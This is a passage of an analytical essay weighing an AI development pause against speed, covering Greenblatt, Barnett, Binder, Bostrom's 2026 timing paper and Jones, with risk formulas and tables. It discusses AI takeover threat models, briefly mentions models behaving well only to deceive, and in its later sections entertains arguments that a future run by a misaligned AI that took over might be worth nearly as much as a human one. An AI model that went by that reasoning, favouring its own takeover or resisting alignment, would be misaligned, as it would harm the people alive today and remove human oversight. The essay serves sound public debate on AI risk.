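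These numbers depend on when the two-year delay happens. Greenblatt would pause only if progress looked likely to be very fast and developers had no safety methods they could confidently rely on. He would aim for at least two and a half years between the automation of AI research and vastly superhuman AI, and he sees no need for a pause if that gap would be longer anyway. He also doesn't assume that the risk would keep halving every two years, since he guessed that a five-year slowdown would roughly halve it too.

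An earlier pause would have a different benefit. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that people trying to prevent a takeover can do more if AI takes longer to arrive, because their money, knowledge and number of researchers have time to grow. It says the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, which would double it every three to seven years. That is slow compared with the hundredfold increase Greenblatt hopes for, but an early pause could also set up the inspections and agreements that a later one would need.

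### Barnett's case for learning through use

Barnett puts the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4 percent. Greenblatt's estimates imply about 6 percent, because he thinks only a quarter of AI takeovers would kill everyone. The two nearly agree about the risk of extinction, and Barnett's case against a pause depends mostly on his view of how technologies become safe.

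In January 2026 Barnett argued that planes, cars, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it in the next version. He gives little credit to abstract thought or laboratory experiments. He thinks AI is following the same path, since successive models have become better at doing what users want and at keeping to their safety rules. In his view, a pause would mostly interrupt this process.

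Opponents of a pause also point to the years before 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose AI to study. Much of the theory those researchers produced has had little bearing on the systems companies later built. Barnett thinks this theory has contributed almost nothing to the safety of existing AI. Greenblatt replies that nearly everyone in the field now agrees. He adds that if work done in advance is worth little, then a larger share of the useful work happens once researchers have powerful AI, which is a reason to make that period longer.

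Aviation history only partly supports Barnett. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in early 1954, Britain grounded the fleet. Engineers put a fuselage in a water tank, repeatedly pressurized it until it burst, and traced the failure to metal fatigue. A redesigned Comet began carrying airline passengers in 1958. Flying the plane revealed the flaw, but fixing it took laboratory work and four years without the plane. Society also survived the crashes and could fix the flaw, but it might not survive an AI takeover.

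Greenblatt's best reply is that very fast progress would remove the feedback Barnett relies on. If each generation of AI lasted only weeks, people would have no time to use it, find its faults and correct them. The pause Greenblatt proposes would keep a capable AI in use for two years, giving people more experience with it than they would otherwise get. This reply is convincing if progress will be that fast. Greenblatt takes Barnett to think that unlikely, and if Barnett is right, ordinary development already leaves time to learn and a pause adds much less. A ban that also took existing models out of use would be harder to defend against Barnett's argument.

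### Whether extra time has made AI safer

The improvement in AI models doesn't show which of them is right. It happened while companies were making models more capable, selling them to more people and doing more safety research, so nobody can say how much each of these contributed. Most of Barnett's evidence also comes from ordinary use. He sees no empirical basis for thinking that models behave well only to deceive us, but a model's helpfulness to millions of customers doesn't show what it would do with a real chance to take control.

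Gan writes that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. He cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thinks safety researchers achieve much more with current models than they could with models from a few years earlier. If so, a year of delay is worth more now than it used to be, but Gan points out that a regulator can't base a rule on this without a number. A direct test would hold a model's ability fixed and compare how often it misbehaves under older and newer safety methods, though testers would count only the failures they could detect.

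Gan's model shows how much depends on the missing number. His inputs come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose worked example gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed. Gan proposes that a lab spend up to a year entirely on safety research and then return to its old schedule. In his model, this plan cuts the risk to 8 percent, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work.

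To get there, the lab must keep the danger below about 1 percent a month, which means halving the danger of its strongest AI nearly six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months, the lab needs at least 17 months for safety research. The schedule allows 30 months in total, including the year of delay. If each halving took more than about five months, no plan could meet both the danger limit and the schedule. The 75 and 8 percent figures therefore follow from the inputs and aren't evidence that a year's delay would work this well.

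### How a delay can add risk

AI that helps with safety research can also be dangerous. One LessWrong contributor imagines a model that makes research ten times faster with a 0.2 percent yearly risk of catastrophe, and a stronger model that makes it 40 times faster with a 5 percent yearly risk. Ten years of ordinary research would take one year with the weaker model, at a risk of 0.2 percent, or three months with the stronger one, at a risk of about 1.25 percent. Using the weaker model is about six times safer, provided that nothing else forces the pause to end early. How people run a pause may therefore matter as much as how long it lasts.

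Computing power that builds up during a pause creates two further dangers. Progress may be faster afterward, leaving developers less time to notice problems at each stage. Cheaper hardware may also let more groups build dangerous AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that small groups may be unable to afford safety teams, and that more competitors would worsen a race and make an agreement harder to reach.

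A commenter under *AI pause will likely backfire* accepts that progress would probably be faster if governments stopped AI and then removed every limit, but replies that nobody proposes this. Labs could also use the extra computing power for safety. In Gan's scenario, a lab that waits a year needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to follow its old development schedule, and can spend the rest on safety. Rules for restarting could require labs to do this.

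A careful developer that waits may also lose its lead to a careless one. The AI Futures Project estimates that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped improving its AI. Suppose a pause would cut the leader's risk from 20 to 10 percent, but a rival whose AI carried a 50 percent risk might overtake the leader. The pause would lower the overall risk only if the chance of being overtaken were below 25 percent. At 25 percent, the overall risk would be 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50, or 20 percent, the same as without the pause.

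Events unrelated to AI can also undo the benefit of a delay. Greenblatt puts the chance of a shock that leads to worse government at 1 percent a year, in a world where the US government is already taking strong action against AI risk. If the government was already careless, a shock would do less harm, but a pause might not achieve much either.

### An early attempt to add up the risks

In 2022, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compared these gains and losses using guesses that a superintelligence built that year would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each extra year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, it put the risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage at about 0.003 percent a year. It concluded that if those were the only other dangers, humanity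 could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without adding much risk.

The risks from other new technologies make such a long wait much less attractive. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other new human-made dangers add up to about 8 percent over the century, or roughly 0.08 percentage points a year. That is still only a twelfth of the one point that a year of safety research was assumed to remove. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* therefore tends to favor delay, but not for centuries. It recommends slowing the other dangerous technologies too, so that people don't face them without an aligned AI's help.

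Its main weakness is the assumption that risk falls in a straight line. As one reader objected, cutting risk from 50 to 49 percent is unlikely to take as long as cutting it from 2 to 1 percent. The assumption also makes every year of waiting equally valuable until the risk reaches zero after 50 years. If progress slows as researchers solve the easier problems, waiting stops being worthwhile while some risk remains.

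### Binder's stopping rule

Damon Binder, whose later work on industrial growth bears on how soon expansion could start, had already published a model of this kind in 2021. Let p(t) be the chance that an AI built after t years is safe, and h the yearly background hazard. The chance that humanity survives the wait and then builds a safe AI is

P(t) = e^(−ht) × p(t)

Waiting longer raises p but lowers the chance of surviving the wait. Waiting pays as long as p grows faster, in proportion to its size, than the hazard:

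p′(t) / p(t) > h

Now suppose the risk from AI starts at r₀ and falls at a steady proportional rate g. The best time to build is when the risk has fallen to

r* = h / (g + h)

which takes ln(r₀ / r*) / g years.

If the AI risk starts at 10 percent and falls by 10 percent of its current level each year, and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, then r* is about 1 percent and humanity should wait about 23 years. At that point, another year of research would cut the AI risk by about 0.1 percentage points, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, and the background hazard for that year would cancel out the gain.

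For someone who counts only the cosmic loss from delay, c replaces h. The best time to build is then about 184 years away, when the risk has fallen to one in a billion. The table gives the best time to build for other yearly losses, with the same starting risk and rate of improvement.

| Yearly loss from waiting | Source of the loss | Risk at which to build | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | Galaxies and starlight lost | 1 in a billion | 184 years |
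| 1 in a million | Natural disasters | 0.001% | 92 years |
| 0.003% | Natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage | 0.03% | 58 years |
| 0.1% | Binder's example | 1% | 23 years |
| 1% | A country's own danger, if it fears nuclear attack | 9% | 1 year |

The background hazard from threats such as pandemics and nuclear war determines the best date to end a delay, and the galaxies lost by waiting barely change it. If the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, including the cosmic loss brings that date forward by about half a minute. These threats are therefore a much stronger argument for acceleration than astronomical waste is.

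The last row also illustrates Binder's warning that a government worried mainly about its own survival may face a higher yearly hazard than humanity does, and so accept far more AI risk than is good for everyone else. He also warns that sharing a safety method could backfire if it made AI safe enough for such a government to build but not safe enough for humanity.

### How the stopping point moves

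A much higher starting risk lengthens the best wait only moderately. With a hazard of 0.1 percent and risk falling by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 23 years if the starting risk is 10 percent and 39 years if it is 50 percent. In both cases it is best to build once the risk has fallen to 1 percent, because that threshold depends only on the hazard and the speed of safety research.

Slower safety research can shorten or lengthen the best wait, depending on the starting risk. If risk falls by only 1 percent of its level each year, the best time to build is when it reaches about 9 percent. Starting from 10 percent, that takes under ten years. But someone who thinks AI built today would be 90 percent likely to cause a catastrophe should wait about 230 years, because even slow progress is worth a lot when the risk is high.

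If the risk is 4 percent, as Barnett estimates for extinction, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it removes at least about 0.1 percentage points, or a fortieth of the risk. He doubts that a pause would remove even that much, so he can reject delay without appealing to lost galaxies. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's estimate of a reduction of at least five percentage points a year should support his pause even if the hazard were many times higher.

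Binder's model also implies a maximum worthwhile delay. If the starting risk from AI is 10 percent and other disasters pose a constant extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, waiting more than 105 years can't be worthwhile, even if it leads to a perfectly safe AI, because the chance that another disaster has destroyed humanity by then exceeds 10 percent. If the yearly risk never falls, people should eventually build the AI however dangerous it is, because waiting forever means certain extinction. Better protection against pandemics and nuclear war would lengthen the maximum delay.

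In practice, the hazard of waiting will probably change during a pause. Rivals get closer, chips accumulate and enforcement becomes harder, so a later year of waiting may do more harm than an early one. Binder also assumes that a misaligned AI would cause extinction and that a safe one would end all other danger. These assumptions may make waiting look more harmful than it is.

Comparing one year's gain with one year's hazard can also lead people to end a delay too soon, because safety research may become more productive later. Suppose a good outcome depends on solving four separate problems. Each has a 50 percent chance of being solved today, and each decade of work halves its chance of failure. The chance of solving all four is 6 percent now, 32 percent after ten years, 59 percent after twenty and 77 percent after thirty. The second decade adds slightly more than the first. With only one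 problem, the second decade would add half as much as the first. People who can't tell which situation they are in could end the delay just before the most useful years, or keep waiting for progress that never comes.

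## How the sum changes when only people alive today count

Almost any gain in safety outweighs the cosmic loss from a year's delay, so the case for faster AI is stronger if it counts only people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI that could cure aging might have saved most of them. Extinction is also a far smaller loss on this person-affecting view than on the impersonal view, which counts future people too.

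The strongest recent argument for speed counts only people alive today and doesn't rely on astronomical waste. Bostrom makes it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper released in February 2026.

### The surgery analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. He thinks building it is more like a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make. Without surgery, the patient will probably die within months. The operation might kill them immediately, but if it works they gain many healthy years. They might also do better to wait for a more skillful surgeon, as long as they don't wait too long.

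His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes a successful launch would lower everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a longer expected life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when x is below about 97 percent.

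The general rule is to launch if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40 in the example), and m₁ is that chance after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. The table gives the highest acceptable risk.

| Years of life left after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
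|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Even if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, a person who wanted to live as long as possible should accept up to a one-in-three chance of extinction. This limit applies to the chance that everyone dies, and Bostrom adds that the acceptable chance of building a misaligned superintelligence could be higher, since such a system might leave some people alive.

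The 97 percent figure comes from comparing building superintelligence with never building it. This makes it less relevant to a pause than it looks, because most people who want a pause want to build superintelligence later and more safely.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model lets people wait while researchers make the AI safer. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady proportional rate r. Expected remaining life is then longest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

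p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

which takes ln(p₀ / p*) / r years. If the risk is already below p*, it's best to launch at once. This is almost the same as Binder's stopping rule, but the yearly loss from waiting is now the average person's 2.5 percent chance of dying, where Binder's example had a 0.1 percent chance of a global catastrophe.

The table shows the best delay for different starting risks.

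| Yearly fall in AI risk | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% of its level | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% of its level | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 15 years |
| 50% of its level | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
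| 90% of its level | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

Bostrom's table lists 14.3 years for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year. This seems to be an error, since his formula gives 31 years.

An early launch is better when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent of its level each year, waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch from 50 to 50.5 percent. That proportional gain of 1 percent is smaller than each person's 2.5 percent chance of dying during the wait, so waiting isn't worthwhile. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the first year raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, which is well worth the wait. Each further year adds less, and after about nine years, when the risk is 19 percent, waiting another year is no longer worthwhile. If the risk falls by 90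 percent a year, nearly all of it is gone in under two years, and waiting longer adds little.

Some readers complained that 1,400 years is an arbitrary number. The number matters a lot when choosing between launching now and never launching, but it barely affects the best time to launch. If a successful launch gave people a million years instead, the best wait in the 9.4-year case would still be 9.1 years.

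The death rate matters much more, and the model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. In the model, everyone has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day are only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. The average person has 40 years left, but most people alive today will die decades from now, when they are old. With a death rate of 0.8 percent and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk has fallen to about 6 percent instead of 19. Someone facing a 10 percent risk should then wait a few years, whereas on Bostrom's numbers they should launch immediately. The difference matters less for long delays, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

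### Discounting, better lives and caution

People may care less about years of life that are further away. At an ordinary discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 1,400 extra years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, while the life people can expect without superintelligence is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never then falls from 97 to 44 percent.

Bostrom then adds the assumptions that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, and that extra years are worth less to someone who already has many. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, and he takes the degree of caution from health economics research. The table gives the best delay when the risk starts at 50 percent, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

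| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% | 29 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years worth less and less | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Making life after the launch even better strengthens the case for launching early only to a limited extent, because people must survive the launch to enjoy it. Waiting still makes sense when the risk is high and falling quickly. With 3 percent discounting and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, even an infinitely good future would justify an immediate launch only if the current risk were below about 34 percent.

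Discounting can also favor either a later or an earlier launch. If life after the launch is longer but no better, impatient people should launch later, because they care less about the distant years they stand to gain. If it is also much better, they should launch sooner, because they don't want to wait for the improvement.

In most of these cases the best delay is under ten years, but launching after that delay can still be very dangerous. With all the assumptions in the last row and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when there is still a 21 percent chance that everyone dies.

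### The old, the sick and the poor

People alive today differ in how much they stand to gain from speed. If the risk again starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, then in the basic model a person with ten years left should want to wait about four months, and a person with 60 years left about 13 years. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

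Many philosophers and economists are prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom argues that prioritarianism favors an earlier launch, because benefits to people who are old, sick or poor would count for more. His argument depends on whether the old are worse off than the young. A 75-year-old has little time left but has already had a long life, and an AI catastrophe would take far more from a child. Some people think 70 years or so is a full life, and that dying before then is a misfortune in a way that dying later isn't. Bostrom accepts that if they are right, the best launch date would be much later.

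He rejects the view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they have a stronger claim than young people who would be put in danger for their benefit.

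### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's more detailed model separates the years before anyone can build superintelligence from a pause between building it and putting it into wide use. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of that pause, when researchers can study the real system and use its help. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year and 5 percent a year for the five years after that. The first 16 months would cut the risk almost in half.

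The best pause in this scenario is about four months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 16 months if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and a little over six years if it starts at 80 percent. Bostrom argues that if developers could also choose how quickly to reach that point, they should often hurry, because a month of safety research is more useful once they have the system to study.

Suppose superintelligence is ten years away, launching it today would carry a 50 percent risk of extinction, and safety research lowers that risk by 5 percent a year until the system exists. Following the normal schedule and then pausing for 16 months would reduce the risk to about 16 percent. If developers could build the system right away, the best choice in the model would be to do so and then pause for 16 months, which leaves a risk of about 26 percent. That choice accepts about ten percentage points of additional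 risk to reach the benefits ten years sooner.

This advice assumes that the burst of safety progress will happen and that developers who have raced to build superintelligence will then be able to stop. Nobody can be sure of either. Greenblatt's proposed pause would also come once AI can do safety research, so he and Bostrom agree that the best time to pause is late. But Bostrom writes that any lead among today's developers is only a few months, while many of his best pauses last over a year. A developer that wanted to pause for 16 months would need its rivals to wait too.

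Developers could use tests to decide when to stop waiting. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, but a more dangerous system fails periodic tests more often. The best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 percent. The improvement is small because Bostrom assumes rare and fairly crude tests, which can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

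Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could be worse than none. Besides the danger that it becomes permanent, he gives these examples:

- A pause that comes too early may look pointless, so people refuse to pause later, when it would help.
- Governments may impose rules that create paperwork and slow down useful products without reducing the real dangers.
- An exemption for national security may move AI work into the military, with less public oversight and more attention to destructive uses.
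- People who campaign for a pause may lose credibility if nobody listens and no disaster follows.

These are real possibilities, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are, and a failed attempt to go faster could have bad side effects too. He also says that the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy. His most favorable comment about a negotiated pause is that if the United States and China were nearly tied, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that the biggest computing centers were idle.

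### What the paper leaves out

Bostrom originally planned to work out the best timing on the impersonal view as well. To keep the paper from getting even longer, he left this for future work, which he says "might never get done". His tables therefore give no weight to the loss of all future generations. He also leaves out stranger considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

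In the basic model of Bostrom's new paper, which counts only people alive today, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about five months when the starting risk is low. In his 2003 paper, the same cut is worth a delay of over 10 million years, because that figure counts everyone who might ever live. The two figures are therefore consistent, and the new paper doesn't show that Bostrom has changed his mind about the cosmic stakes.

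The paper is still labeled version 1.0, and Bostrom has said that he will post any revision on his own site. In August 2026, the selected papers on his home page included no revised version and no sequel taking the impersonal perspective, though they didn't include the original either. Existing copies already differ slightly. In the PDF, Bostrom writes that it becomes "clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the copy he posted for discussion he writes "plausible" instead.

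### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of making a reckless case for speed while leaving himself a way to disown it. Bostrom can answer objections by saying he was only exploring one moral view. Haggstrom thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially when the analysis they postpone might come too late to matter.

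Bostrom told a reader with a similar complaint that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated and more plausible view, and that it's useful to study the parts separately. He also conceded that people may well quote the paper misleadingly. His defense of the research is reasonable, since philosophers often work out what follows from views they don't hold. But anyone who wants to base a policy on his tables would first have to decide how much the other parts count.

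Future generations don't need to count for much to change the result. One reader changed the basic model so that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, this moves the latest acceptable launch from about 9 years away to about 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19 percent to 6 percent.

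Several readers pointed out that ordinary people want their children to live happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom discusses love of family and thinks it roughly cancels out, because old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want an earlier one for their parents and grandparents. Haggstrom replies that this covers only people who are already alive, and that he and many others also care about future generations. He suspects the average person wouldn't accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000.

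Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Heart patients decide for themselves whether to have surgery, but a superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. Haggstrom wants the support of a solid majority, but he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom replies to a similar point that you can study what would be good for people without settling who should decide. That's true, but much of the surgery analogy's appeal comes from the fact that we let patients risk their own lives.

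A reader raised another good objection based on a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The reader imagined killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the remaining 3 percent could live another 1,400 years. The average is 42 years per person, more than the 40 they would otherwise have, so the killing comes out ahead in the simple model. Almost everyone would find this monstrous. It gets the same score as a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone lives another 1,400 years, because the score depends only on the average number of years. Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival would see a big difference, since the massacre leaves about 240 million people alive and the gamble will probably leave nobody.

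Another critic argued that earlier generations were also all going to die, so by this reasoning they should have accepted almost any risk of extinction for a small chance of living for centuries, and humanity would probably not have lasted long. Bostrom replied that voters and governments care little about people in the far future, or even about foreigners alive today, so the person-affecting view is broader than the one most societies act on. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none, and this seems right. Governments plan for nuclear waste that will be dangerous for centuries, which would make no sense if they cared only about people now alive.

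Readers also complained that the paper treats superintelligence as almost the only way to live much longer. Bostrom does find that people should be willing to wait longer if ordinary medicine sharply reduces death rates, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. If medicine had a one-in-five chance of giving people alive today the same 1,400 years, they could expect an average of 312 more years without superintelligence. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between building it now and never building it would then drop from 97 to 78 percent.

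Other readers mentioned cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. He doubts either will help many people soon, since hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and research on aging has moved slowly. He thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed up this research, which would be another reason to pause late.

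### Selfish reasons to pay for safety

AI risk can still matter when only people alive today count. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. His main calculation gives no weight to future generations.

US government agencies value an American life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is therefore worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output to limit the damage.

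How much to spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone after ten years, and half of that risk is removable. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. Even with this poor return, he finds that it is best to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade. If people also valued a future population as large as the present one, the figure would rise to 29.5 percent.

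Since nobody knows the right inputs, he ran the model ten million times with different ones. The optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of output a year, and it was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or the money did too little to reduce it. His conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that spending money can make AI safer.

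Jones's and Bostrom's views are largely compatible. Jones found in earlier work that people should accept fairly large risks from AI if it would help them live longer, but people can accept a risk and still have reason to spend a lot to reduce it. Suppose, in Bostrom's basic model, that more money made an initial 50 percent risk fall by 50 percent a year instead of 10 percent. The best wait would shrink from 9.4 years to 3.9, the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to about 3 percent, and the average person could expect about 320 more years of life. Someone who wants superintelligence soon for their own sake therefore has a strong reason to want much more safety research first.

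## What a future run by misaligned AI would be worth

The argument for putting safety ahead of speed treats an AI takeover like an asteroid strike that kills everyone. Barnett thinks the two are very different, because an AI that took over could settle the stars itself and perhaps fill them with minds whose lives matter as much as ours. In January 2026 he called this a "catastrophe of replacement", and his argument runs as follows:

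1. Bostrom ranks safety above speed because an existential catastrophe would leave the cosmos empty of value.
2. A misaligned AI that destroyed humanity would probably survive and expand into space.
3. On an impartial view, a mind counts the same whether it runs on cells or on chips.
4. So a takeover might cost the far future little or nothing.
5. What remains is the harm to people alive today, which has to be weighed against the lives that faster AI could save.

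Unlike the e/acc writers who welcome machine successors, Barnett thinks human extinction would be a disaster, mainly because of the people it would kill. He therefore compares the same things as Bostrom's 2026 paper, though he gives some weight to future generations.

### How close to equal the two futures must be

Let m be the value of an AI-run future as a share of a good human-guided one. The usual safety argument puts m near 0, and Barnett thinks it could be around 1. A takeover loses 1 − m of the good future, so cutting the risk of one by a percentage point gains 0.01 × (1 − m). If a year's delay loses c, the longest delay that this cut would justify is

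T = 0.01 × (1 − m) / c

With c at 1 in 10 billion and m at 0.9, T is 10 million years. If lost stars were the only harm from waiting, an AI-run future nine-tenths as good as a human one would make almost no difference to the choice between speed and safety. A single year of delay would outweigh one percentage point of takeover risk only if m were within about one part in 100 million of 1.

The last column of the table adds a 0.1 percent chance each year that some other disaster, such as a nuclear war, leaves neither humans nor AI to settle the stars.

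| m | Share of a good future lost in a takeover | Delay worth one point of takeover risk, counting lost stars only | The same, with a 0.1% yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 200% | 200 million years | 20 years |
| 0 | 100% | 100 million years | 10 years |
| 0.25 | 75% | 75 million years | 7.5 years |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10 million years | 1 year |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 100,000 years | 4 days |
| 0.99999999 | 0.000001% | 1 year | 3 seconds |

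Barnett's argument is much stronger in the last column. If m is 0.9, an asteroid or a war that ended all intelligent life would be ten times as bad as a takeover, and it would make sense to accept more AI risk to get past such dangers sooner. Greenblatt's two-year pause would still be worthwhile, since he expects it to remove at least five percentage points of takeover risk for each year of delay, but a pause that removed half a point a year would not be.

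If m is above 1, an AI takeover makes the far future better. At 1.1, each extra percentage point of takeover risk adds a thousandth of the value of a good future, ten million times what humanity would gain by starting a year earlier. For the sake of the far future, someone who believed this would have little reason to hurry and a strong reason to stop aligning AI with human wishes. It would be better still to persuade people to build the superior AI on purpose and hand over the galaxies without anyone being killed.

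If m is below 0, the AI-run future is worse than an empty universe, so postponing it is a benefit and a takeover is worse than the asteroid.

### The charge of favoring our own species

Barnett argues that many effective altruists who want to delay AI are motivated by attachment to the human species, though they believe they are reasoning as impartial utilitarians. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he separates three things a person might care about: the welfare of all minds, the survival of humanity as a species, and the lives of people who exist now. He thinks only the second clearly supports a long delay. Someone with that priority would delay a cure for aging by 100 years, even though billions of people would die as a result, to make human extinction one percentage point less likely. He rejects this view partly because it discriminates by species.

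He also points out that every generation, including ours, dies and leaves the world to people with somewhat different values, and that few of us regard this as the end of everything worthwhile. He asks why replacement by AI should be so much worse.

Barnett imagines two scenarios to test how much people care about the species. In the first, everyone alive gets 100 years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, after which conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the second, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and a new set of biological humans takes over. He expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, but the first scenario also gives them a century of happiness. That choice would show that people care more about their own lives than about the species, but not how much they care about what comes after them. A better test would give the present generation the same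 fate in both cases and change only the successors.

Many of the people Barnett accuses can reply that they care about what the successors do, regardless of what they are made of. Christiano made this point in a 2018 essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He expects that both sides may want the universe to contain a great many AIs eventually, but disagree about whether to hand it to whichever AI comes first or keep the chance to think about which kind to build. A simple way to test Barnett's charge is to ask someone who fears a takeover whether they would mind a galaxy full of happy, thoughtful machines that humans had deliberately created. If they would, Barnett is right about them; otherwise, their objection to a takeover is about values.

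Two commenters on Grace's essay disagreed sharply about this. One was very happy that the australopithecines, early relatives of modern humans, hadn't won their own battle against evolution. The other suggested in reply that if our chimpanzee-like ancestors could have chosen what their descendants would be like, they should have asked for creatures who were kinder to chimpanzees. Both reactions are understandable, but we are judging a transition that we benefited from.

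### Whether AI would be conscious

A civilization of machines that felt nothing might be worth no more than an empty universe. Bostrom has compared such a future to a Disneyland without children. On views that value only conscious experience, m would then be zero.

Barnett thinks consciousness is probably common among sophisticated minds. Octopuses seem to be conscious, and their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive worm that lived over 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved at least twice. Leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind handles information. Under global workspace theory, for example, we become conscious of something when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. A computer could do that too. Barnett adds that AIs trained to act in the physical world would face some of the same pressures that shaped animals.

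Octopuses are good evidence that consciousness doesn't need a human brain, but weaker evidence that software could be conscious, since octopuses, like humans, are animals with nerves and bodies to protect. Theories of consciousness are also disputed, and even if one of them is right, an AI built for efficiency might lack the features that theory requires.

Suppose an AI civilization has a 70 percent chance of being conscious and would otherwise be just as good as a human one. Its expected value is then 0.7 times that of the human one. In the discussion under *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett responds to the objection that AIs may not be conscious by saying that they might be more conscious than humans, or have more valuable lives per unit of energy. For m to reach 1, a conscious AI civilization would have to be about 1.43 times as valuable as a human-guided one.

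Machine minds in a future run by misaligned AI could have richer lives than humans do, but people who kept control could build such minds too. If machines turned out to feel nothing, people could instead settle other star systems with biological humans, as in Bostrom's lower estimate. A misaligned AI might not care whether machines felt anything.

Consciousness matters less in Barnett's own view. In a comment on Grace's essay, he said he is an illusionist, meaning he thinks consciousness as people usually imagine it doesn't exist. He is also a preference utilitarian, meaning he thinks what matters is whether beings get what they want. He would give moral weight to any complex agent that makes long-term plans, however strange its desires.

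### What the AI would do with the stars

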